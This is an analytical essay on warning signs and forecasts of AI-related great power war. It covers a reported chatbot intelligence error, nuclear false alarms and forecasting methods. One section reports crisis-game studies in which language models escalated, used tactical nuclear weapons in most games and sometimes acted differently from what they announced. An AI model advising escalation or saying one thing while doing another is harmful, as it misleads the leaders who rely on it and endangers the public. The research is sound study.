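| All interstate wars | 0.52 | 2007, or 2025 in the Uppsala data | 60 years |
| Crises between great powers | 0.5 (assumed) | 2021 | 65 years |
| Great power wars | 0.05 | No current list | 630 years |
| Systemic wars | 0.02 | No current list | 1,600 years |

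Disputes are the most reasonable compromise, provided that somebody extends the data past 2014 under the same rules and reports how serious each dispute was, since a count alone would be of little use.

### News and markets

Newspapers and financial markets react every day, so measures built on them have plenty of data. The economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello publish an index of geopolitical risk, which is the share of articles in major English-language newspapers that discuss wars, terrorism, nuclear threats, military buildups and similar dangers. One version goes back to 1900. They also separate articles about threats from articles about events that have already happened, because only those about threats could give advance warning.

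The index jumped at the outbreak of both World Wars, which was too late to forecast them. It also reached one of its highest levels after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when no great power war was expected. There have been too few great power wars since 1900 to estimate how often a high reading comes before one.

Journalists also now write a great deal about autonomous weapons and the rivalry between America and China over AI, and these articles can raise the index even if neither government has become more willing to fight. Because the index is built on a few newspapers, it also depends on what American and British editors find interesting. The threat series is still a useful check on the dispute data because it covers the years that those data miss.

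Market prices have a different advantage, since investors lose money when they are wrong. But prices gave little warning in the most important test available, the outbreak of the First World War. The historian Niall Ferguson found that the great powers' bond prices barely reacted to the growing danger in 1914 until the last week of July, although Archduke Franz Ferdinand had been killed on June 28. The London Stock Exchange had closed by July 31.

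Bond prices were no more useful as a warning even if the investors had good reason to stay calm, as they may have had. They had lived through two crises over Morocco and two Balkan wars since 1905 without a general war, and anyone who sold bonds each time had lost money. If the chance of a great power war in a given year was only a few percent, calm prices were reasonable even in the year it happened, and we can't conclude from a single war that they were wrong.

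Nuclear weapons weaken the signal further, because a trader who correctly bets on a nuclear war may have no way to collect. Prices are more likely to reflect the chance of a survivable crisis, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Bond yields also depend on expected growth and government borrowing, both of which AI is changing for reasons unconnected with war. An analyst would therefore have trouble isolating the effect of a small change in war risk.

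## AI-related near misses and military practices as warning signs

Disputes, crises and market prices don't show whether AI played a part in them. Some possible warning signs involve AI directly, such as an AI error that nearly causes a clash, or a new military rule that lets software act with less human checking. The best-known case so far became public on September 18, 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026, CNN) reported that the American military had prepared that spring, during the war with Iran, to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Because of a chatbot's mistake, an intelligence report had described the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

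### The ship and the chatbot

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a near miss that began when an analyst in the military's Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military and looked like any other. Officials called off the operation only after they went back to the underlying intelligence.

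Some of these claims are better supported than others. The table follows CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of them |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
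| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown to CNN |

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

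A few days later, three senior Democratic senators called for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the strike on the school in Minab. Their letter relies on press reports, so it is not a second confirmation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes the failures.

The incident probably happened roughly as CNN described it, since four people agreed on the central point. The claim that it "almost started a war" is much less certain and is one person's opinion. Biddle goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, the crew or the Chinese navy to resist, and both governments to escalate to nuclear war.

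The early steps have some precedents. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. In late 2025 American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, removed Chinese-made components that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile program, and let the ship continue, according to the newsletter article *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

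Boarding a ship usually doesn't lead to war, and intelligence agencies could misidentify a Chinese cargo long before they used chatbots. AI may still make such errors more frequent. A CNN source quoted in the same newsletter said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

### Why no war dataset would include it

The incident killed nobody, so it falls far below the death thresholds of the Correlates of War list and the Uppsala data. It probably wouldn't count as a militarized dispute either, because the preparations were secret and stopped short of a boarding. The compilers of the crisis data look for leaders who believe they face a threat, and there is no sign that China's leaders knew of the incident.

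The dispute data stop in 2014. If they covered later years and the Americans had boarded the ship, a compiler might have recorded the boarding as a use of force, the same category as Canada's seizure of four salmon boats.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, is a more natural place for such a case. It already includes The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). But it can only include what journalists find out. A count based on news articles would also be misleading, because dozens of outlets repeated CNN's story within days, all relying on the same few people.

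### How engineers use near misses

Like great power wars, plane crashes and reactor meltdowns are rare, so safety engineers study incidents that nearly became crashes or meltdowns. They do this in two main ways.

The simpler way is to find how many near misses there are for each accident. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched the records from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The records had contained a warning for years, and nobody had acted on it. (One collision for 85 very close passes would overstate the usual danger, because investigators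 picked this airport after the crash.)

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their risk by counting them, so engineers study incidents in which one safeguard failed and calculate the chance that the rest would also have failed. Suppose a fault disables one of three safeguards, and the other two fail once in 50 and once in 100 uses. If those failures are independent, the incident had a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. Ten such incidents in 1,000 reactor-years would imply about two meltdowns per million reactor-years. The American nuclear regulator has run a program of this kind since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident.

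The method works because engineers can test a pump thousands of times to learn how often it fails, but nobody can test a president's decisions that way. For the Chinese ship, an optimist might put the chance that officials would miss the error at 50 percent, the chance that a boarding would turn deadly at 10 percent, and the chance that deaths would lead to war at 1 percent. Multiplying these gives a 0.05 percent chance of war. A pessimist who chose 80, 30 and 10 percent would get 2.4 percent, which is 48 times higher. The precedents suggest that the optimist is closer on whether a boarding would turn deadly, but there is very little evidence about whether deaths would lead to war.

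### Secret, leaked and newly discovered incidents

Instead of estimating the chance of war, an analyst could track whether near misses become more common. This works only if the share of incidents that become public stays about the same. That share is fairly stable in aviation, because radar records every flight and pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Most military near misses, by contrast, are kept secret.

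Suppose there are ten serious AI errors a year and the public learns of 5 percent of them, or one every two years. If leaks and investigations raise that share to 20 percent, the public will learn of two a year, and the apparent rate will quadruple even though the danger has not changed.

This could happen soon. The senators asked investigators to find out whether other significant failures had gone undisclosed. AI companies have also begun to look for misuse of their own products. Schuler describes a case from September in which Anthropic found that a user linked to Iran had used Claude to help build a system for tracking American naval positions. Such findings are useful, but an increase in them may only mean that the companies are searching harder.

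Leaks are also selective. People leak incidents that are dramatic or that embarrass an opponent inside the government, and American officials talk to reporters far more than Chinese officials do. A list based on leaks would make the American military look like the main source of danger, regardless of what was happening in the Chinese military.

The ship incident shows that a false report can get aircraft into the air, but also that somebody checked in time. If armies improve their checks, they will catch more errors just before an operation, so the number of near misses could rise as the risk falls.

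### Nuclear false alarms

Missile-warning systems provide the longest record of near misses between great powers. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false warnings. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning satellite registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, although Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance.

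According to American figures, officers had to evaluate whether a signal was a possible threat 1,152 times from 1977 to 1984, an average of 144 times a year. The annual number rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Relations between the superpowers worsened over those years, but a new sensor or a lower threshold for calling an evaluation could have produced the same rise. No comparable figures are public for later years.

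This count adds almost nothing to an estimate of the risk of war. If 1,152 alerts led to no war, the chance of war per alert was probably below 0.26 percent (about 3 divided by 1,152). At 144 alerts a year, that gives an upper limit of about 37 percent a year. Dividing 3 by the eight years without war gives the same limit, because the number of alerts cancels out. To improve the estimate, an analyst needs separate evidence about how likely leaders are to believe a false alarm.

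In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia by modelling each step from a false alarm to a launch. Their 90 percent range ran from roughly 0.02 to 7 percent, with the top about 350 times the bottom.

Timing probably matters more than the number of alarms. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Suppose there is one serious false alarm and one week of acute crisis each year. If the two are independent, an alarm will coincide with a crisis about once in 52 years. If AI doubled both the number of alarms and the time spent in crisis, this would happen about once in 13 years. Anyone counting near misses should therefore also record how tense relations were at the time. The ship incident happened during a war, which makes it more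 worrying than the same error in a quiet month.

The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s. A sign that becomes visible ten years late is of little use to a forecaster.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments mostly agree in public that a machine should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said so in 2024, and in December of that year Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that he wanted AI to speed up human decisions, with people still in control. Late that year, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and the United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it.

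The Trump administration has also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era order on the use of AI in national security, as the senators complained in the letter that IANS covers. The rules that accompanied the order prohibited removing people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The revocation doesn't mean that anyone has removed people from those steps, and the 2024 law still provides some protection.

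Mistaken warnings are a bigger concern than automated launches. The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from both satellites and radar. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack on a given day, and the two were independent, both would do so on 1 day in a million. If the same AI model interpreted both sets of data, one flaw could make both show a false attack at once, and the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

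Outsiders are unlikely to learn about such a change from the American or Russian military. China has been surprisingly open about some of its purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of procurement notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, which show that it wants AI for command, intelligence and targeting. But a notice is only a request, and the most sensitive projects probably never appear in one. China could also stop publishing notices as the work became more serious, and a count of them would then fall to zero.

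### Time for human review

No military regularly publishes how long people get to check AI recommendations, so analysts have tried to infer it from the pace of operations. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the Iran war.

American forces hit a thousand or more targets in those 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't show how long a person spent reviewing each target. Twenty officers working in parallel could have spent 29 minutes on each, and planners may have checked many of the targets months before.

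Giving officers more time to review an AI's advice may not help much either, because they could still defer to it. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton School research that found people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

A better measure would be how often reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A military could add false entries to practice target lists in the same way. If reviewers caught 90 out of 100 planted errors one year and 60 the next, the military would see the decline without waiting for an accident. The results would probably stay secret, though an auditor could publish the trend without the details.

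Auditors already publish a cruder measure. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies for Congress. The audit found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. This number is reliable and anyone can track it, but filling the other seven posts might not have stopped an analyst in the Pacific from trusting a chatbot.

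### Rules on human control

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't set a minimum time for review or require a person to approve every shot, so the military can automate a great deal without changing the rule.

Official priorities have shifted toward speed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly on AI as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Schuler adds that the Pentagon has kept its principles for responsible AI, but that tools and safety procedures vary between commands, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

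In *AI on the battlefield*, Desmarais (2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) calls unprecedented. The dispute is evidence that the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the military does in the field, because a government may refuse a company's conditions simply to avoid letting a supplier set policy.

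Practice can also differ from the rules, which makes both hard to track. According to The Wall Street Journal, President Trump declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, then launched the air attack on Iran with their help within hours. A forecaster who relied on the declaration to predict whether the military would use the tools would have been wrong.

International rules are weaker still. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed voluntary principles. Neither the United States nor China did, though the United States had endorsed a similar document two years earlier. The change is notable, but the principles were never binding, and the new administration has withdrawn from many agreements unrelated to AI.

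### Talks and hotlines

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the two countries had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. If the boarding had gone ahead, a working channel would have let the Americans explain their mistake before China responded.

A government may not answer a hotline during a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has also suspended talks as a punishment, cancelling several military dialogues in 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan and halting arms control talks in 2024 over weapons sales to the island. A suspension is therefore mostly a sign of anger about a dispute outside the talks. It could still raise the risk of war, because the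 two sides lose a way to correct mistakes when they are most suspicious of each other.

Governments' restraint may be more revealing. Chinese analysts quoted by Feng responded to the ship story by calling for more cooperation with the United States on AI safety. Feng writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper often fiercely critical of America, so the mild tone suggests Beijing did not want a confrontation over the story.

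How long one side takes to answer a routine test call would be a better measure than the number of meetings. Militaries could run such tests weekly, and both sides would have the results. But either side could answer test calls promptly and ignore real ones.

### Attacks on data centers and talk of preventive war

Amazon reported in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was then retaliating across the Gulf for the American and Israeli attack. The strikes show that data centers are now targets in war, but they are poor evidence for the preventive route, because the war had begun for other reasons and no great power was attacking another's AI research.

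A peacetime attack on a site where a rival trains its most advanced models might be the clearest sign on this list. Outages and satellite images would make a physical attack difficult to hide, though a cyberattack or arson could pass for an accident. But this sign would come very late, perhaps on the first day of the war.

Threats might come sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that sees a rival approaching AI dominance will sabotage the rival's AI projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter a reckless race, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear war. But Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google and Wang is the founder of an AI company, and they were not speaking for the US government.

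If officials began to make such threats, that would deserve attention, particularly if military doctrine or budgets changed to match. Threats alone would be weak evidence of a planned attack, because a government may make them to get a better deal on AI limits or to please voters. A government that did plan an attack would have good reason to keep quiet, as Japan did in 1904, so the absence of threats is only weak evidence of safety.

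### Language models in crisis games

Researchers can run language models through many simulated nuclear crises, which they can't do with real governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had one model control eight fictional nations for 14 turns in each simulation. On every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. The team tested five models in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms, and a few simulations ended in nuclear strikes.

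Those models are long out of date. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a much larger test, with 400 scenarios written by experts. The models they tested differed considerably in how aggressive their recommendations were. Qwen2, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate game in 2026, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model surrendered or fully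 accommodated its opponent. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other backed down only 18 percent of the time.

These numbers aren't estimates of the chance of nuclear war. Payne designed the scenarios as nuclear crises, so they leave out the years without a crisis. Small changes to the rules also changed the results a lot. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game that had no fixed end, but in games with a deadline it turned aggressive and won 75 percent.

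More fundamentally, the games test language models, and no great power has put one in charge. Unlike a national leader, a model has no cities to lose, no election to win and no generals to keep loyal. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices were often similar to the experts', but the models differed significantly on particular actions, and their behavior changed with the instructions they received.

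The games are more informative about the risk that AI gives leaders bad advice. If militaries use language models to draft options in a crisis, it is useful to know which models tend to recommend force. Researchers could run the same set of games on every new model and track how often each one recommends force. If a new model did so more often than earlier ones, that would be a reason to keep it out of a command center, but it should hardly change a forecast of war unless there was also evidence that leaders were following its advice.

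### The signs compared

Tests with planted errors would be the most useful addition, because they measure a weakness directly and could show a change within a year. A peacetime attack on a data center would be the hardest to dismiss of the signs outsiders can already see. Speeches and talks are the easiest of those signs to follow, but also the easiest to stage. The table's entries for false alarms and manipulation are judgments.

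| Sign | Route to war | How often | Public source | Likely false alarms | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses involving AI | Misplaced trust in AI advice | Few known; true number secret | Leaks, inspectors' reports | More leaks, harder searching, better checks | Easy to hide or leak selectively |
| Nuclear false alarms | Mistaken retaliation under time pressure | 144 evaluated alerts a year in 1977–84; now secret | Old American figures, memoirs | New sensors, lower thresholds | Easy to hide |
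| AI in nuclear warning and command | Less reliable warning, less time to decide | Policy changes every few years | Laws, budgets, procurement notices | Upgrades that keep sensors independent | Easy to hide |
| Time and quality of human review | Misplaced trust in AI advice | Could be measured monthly | Audits, investigations of accidents | Fast strikes on targets checked earlier | Easy unless auditors run the tests |
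| Rules on human control | Misplaced trust, cheaper force | A few changes a year | Directives, contracts, summit texts | Quarrels with suppliers | Moderate; armies can ignore rules |
| US–China talks and hotlines | Misread intentions | A few meetings a year | Official announcements | Suspensions over Taiwan or trade | Very easy |
| Attacks on AI data centers | Preventive attack | Very rare; known strikes came during a war | Company reports, satellite images | Strikes in wars with other causes, accidents | Hard for bombs, easier for cyberattacks |
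| Official talk of preventive action | Preventive attack | Rare | Speeches, military doctrine | Bluffing, domestic politics | Very easy |
| Language models in crisis games | Hawkish AI advice | As often as researchers run them | Published studies | New instructions, scenarios or model versions | Easy, by choosing the scenario |

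## Turning indicators into forecasts

A forecaster needs a starting probability before using a warning sign to update it. Several groups publish probabilities of great power war, but they use different definitions and time spans. Converting the probabilities to annual rates makes them easier to compare. If the chance of at least one war in T years is p, the annual rate is −ln(1 − p) ÷ T, assuming the rate stays constant.

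### Current forecasts of great power war

In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries whether another world war, meaning a war among great powers on several fronts, would break out within ten years. Over 40 percent expected one (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues 2026, *Welcome to 2036*). IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036* puts the share at 41.2 percent.

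The 41 percent is the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability of war. Suppose they said yes if they thought a world war was at least as likely as not, and no otherwise. The group's average probability could then be anywhere from 21 percent, if every yes meant 50 percent and every no meant zero, to 71 percent, if every yes meant certainty and every no meant just under 50 percent. Those averages imply annual rates of 2.3 and 12 percent, so the survey is compatible with very different forecasts.

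Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, asks for probabilities directly. In September 2026, about 3,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 22 percent on its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* To count, the war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30 percent of the world's economy or half its population. The forecast was 20 percent in March 2023. Had the implied annual risk stayed the same, the forecast would have fallen to about 18 percent by September 2026, because less time remained before 2050. The implied annual risk has therefore risen by more than a quarter. Metaculus lists the approach of human-level or superhuman AI among the reasons for a higher forecast, but doesn't say how much it adds.

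The way a forecasting question defines a great power can affect its answer more than events do. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked Metaculus users when any two of the ten biggest military spenders would next be at war. In early 2023 the median answer was 2048, but Metaculus later resolved the question to 21 April 2024, probably because Ukraine's wartime spending had moved it into the top ten alongside Russia. A newer question defines great powers by economic size, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its median answer is April 2045, but only 19 people have made forecasts.

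80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the chance of some kind of great power war at about one in three, over a period it gives both as "before 2050" and as roughly 30 years. It also quotes combined forecasts from June 2023 for three pairs of countries: 17 percent for the United States and China before 2035, 19 percent for China and India before 2035, and 20 percent for the United States and Russia before 2050. Together these imply about 4 percent a year, more than twice the rate implied by the guide's estimate, perhaps because some of the forecasting questions count smaller wars.

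Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, for the Forecasting Research Institute report *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The researchers asked them whether fighting between particular pairs of states would kill more than 500 people in one calendar year before 2030. The rates below assume a period of five and a half years.

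| Forecast | Chance | Rough annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues: world war within ten years | 41% said yes | 2.3% to 12% |
| Metaculus: "World War Three" before 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Newer question listed by Barnett: next great power war | Median 2045 | 3.5% |
| 80,000 Hours: any great power war | One in three | 1.4% to 1.7% |
| Williams and colleagues: US–China fighting, experts | 10% | 1.9% |
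| The same, superforecasters | 6% | 1.1% |
| US–Russia fighting, experts | 5% | 0.9% |
| The same, superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Most of these rates lie between 1 and 4 percent, on either side of Braumoeller's 2 percent for systemic war. Many of the forecasters probably started from the same historical base rates, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

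None of these questions is about how much AI changes the chance of a great power war. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 56 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs in general, and 32 percent expected a negative one. Williams and colleagues came closer by asking how a policy of assessing AI risks would change the chance that nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045. The median expert thought it would cut that chance by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. These estimates suggest both groups thought AI contributed to the risk, but they are about the effect of a policy, not of AI itself.

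To estimate AI's effect directly, researchers could ask the same forecasters how likely a great power war is by 2040 if armies adopt AI quickly, and how likely it is if they adopt it slowly. The difference between the two forecasts wouldn't be purely AI's effect, since governments that fear war may adopt AI faster.

### Why nobody can tell who is right

The usual way to grade a forecaster is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose Ann says every year that the chance of a systemic war is 2 percent, and Ben says 4 percent. After a peaceful year, Ann scores 0.0004 and Ben 0.0016. After a year in which war breaks out, Ann scores 0.9604 and Ben 0.9216. One war therefore gives Ben about as large an advantage as Ann gains from 32 years of peace.

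Ben will have the better score only if at least two wars occur in 50 years. If his forecast is right, the chance of that is about 59 percent, so the scores would identify him as the better forecaster only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Ann's and Ben's forecasts match the two hypotheses in the earlier test for a doubling, so telling them apart to the same standard would also take 450 years.

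More forecasters wouldn't make the forecasts easier to grade, since all 3,300 people on the Metaculus question are predicting the same event, which will have only one outcome. Past surveys are hard to grade for the same reason. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but the median forecast had also made that the more likely result. Some questions are never resolved. Metaculus annulled ForkLeaf's *Will the next "Great Power" war be a nuclear war?* after 31 forecasters had given a median of 23 percent.

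### Grading forecasters on shorter questions

One partial remedy is to score forecasters on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the forecasts of those who do well. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in its 2022 tournament, which paired long-run questions about nuclear catastrophe with one about whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030.

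The events also have to be fairly common. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether China will invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the next six months. In December 2025 the consensus forecast was 1 percent. Dividing the years into six-month periods produces more questions about a rare event, but nearly all of them resolve as no, and they contain no more information than the same years taken together.

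The Council on Foreign Relations asks about likelier events. According to Council on Foreign Relations' *Five takeaways CFR's 2026 conflict risk assessment*, its experts gave 28 of 30 scenarios at least a 50 percent chance of occurring in 2026, including a crisis between China and Taiwan. If only seven of the 28 had happened by the end of the year, the experts would almost certainly have been too pessimistic. With independent scenarios and honest 50 percent chances, so few would occur less than 1 percent of the time. (Whether a war has "intensified" is a matter of opinion, though, so somebody has to set the thresholds beforehand.)

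Forecasts of common events quickly show which forecaster is more accurate. If one forecaster says 20 percent and another says 40 percent on each of a series of similar, independent questions, about 30 questions are enough to meet the standard that takes Ann and Ben 450 years.

But someone who is good at these questions may still be bad at forecasting very rare events, and the Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about them. Forecasting 40 percent when the true probability is 20 percent adds 0.04 to the score on average. Forecasting 2 percent when the true probability is 0.5 percent is a much larger error in proportion, but it adds only about 0.0002. This matters when choosing between experts and superforecasters. Williams and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The superforecasters'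 record is a good reason to lean toward their number, but a fivefold error at low probabilities would barely have affected that record.

### Conflict models and AI forecasters

Statistical models that forecast conflict are most useful for wars that have already begun. VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths from fighting by country and month, up to three years ahead. It is trained on Uppsala's conflict data, and much of its skill comes from using recent violence to predict more violence. That pattern is little help in forecasting war between two great powers at peace. The training data contain no war between the United States and China, so a forecast near zero mostly reflects a lack of examples. VIEWS also combines civil wars with wars between states, so a good overall score doesn't show that it can predict wars between states.

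AI forecasters, which are language models that read the news and give probabilities, have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they scored better than the general crowd but clearly worse than a group of experts. On the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved so much since that projection that they may well have already caught up on questions like those in the benchmark.

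Those comparisons still don't test forecasts of great power war. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common designs. In one, people answer 20 questions each from a set of 200. In the other, about ten experts compete with combined AI systems on around 100 questions. No great power war began during any of these contests, so the results could not show whether an estimate of 0.5 percent or 5 percent was closer to the true risk.

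Testing models on past wars doesn't solve the problem, because a model asked in 2026 to forecast July 1914 was trained on accounts of what happened. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1914, but that would still test it on only one war. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the technology specialist Tess deBlanc-Knowles says AI predicts best where patterns are stable and historical data plentiful, as with near-term weather. Great power war has no stable patterns and little historical data.

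AI forecasters could be useful for making large numbers of estimates. A person needs hours to estimate how dozens of possible events would change the risk of war, while a model can do it in minutes and check that the answers are consistent. But runs of the same model aren't independent, so averaging a thousand of them doesn't remove a mistake they share.

### Choosing questions by how much they would change

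The second partial remedy is to look for near-term questions whose answers would change the long-run forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) presents a method for finding such questions, using the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as the test case.

They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability for the final outcome, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change it a lot. The team turned these into 75 precise questions. For each one, eight superforecasters estimated the chance of a yes, the chance of the final outcome after a yes, and the chance after a no. From these three numbers the team calculated the question's value of information, which is how much the forecaster expects to learn from the answer:

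value = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D measures the distance between the new forecast and the old one. If the forecast moves from p to q, then D = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)).

Estimates from Williams and colleagues show why the formula is useful. The median expert initially put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 5 percent. A deliberate nuclear detonation (other than a test) before 2030 would quadruple that estimate, while a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply it by 2.3. The invasion is still the better question, because experts gave it a 25 percent chance and the detonation only 1 percent.

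| Event before 2030 | Chance | Forecast after yes | Forecast after no | Value | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 0.0014 | 0.7% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 0.0126 | 6.4% |

The question about Taiwan is about nine times as informative, partly because a peaceful answer would also teach something. (The "after no" figures are the ones that keep each forecast consistent, and combining medians in this way is rough.)

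McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The result is promising, but it rests on eight people's guesses about how they would change their minds, which can't be checked until the questions resolve. Even the best question removed only about 6 percent of the uncertainty on average. The method also takes a lot of work.

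The same approach can show which signs forecasters would ignore. In the nuclear survey, the median participant would not change the forecast after a summit between rivals, a North Korean nuclear test, or evidence that missile submarines had become easier to find. The submarine result is surprising because hidden submarines are central to the argument that AI could make retaliation less secure. Participants also disagreed about whether an accidental nuclear detonation should raise or lower the forecast. About half the experts would raise it, but roughly 15 percent of participants would lower it because the shock might push governments to act.

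### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that AI has doubled the annual rate of systemic war from 2 to 4 percent, and a 70 percent chance that it has left the rate unchanged. The forecast for the coming year is the weighted average, 0.7 × 2 plus 0.3 × 4, or 2.6 percent.

Then a sign appears that is three times as likely if AI has doubled the rate as if it has not. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, or a probability of about 56 percent. The new forecast is 0.44 × 2 percent plus 0.56 × 4 percent, or 3.1 percent.

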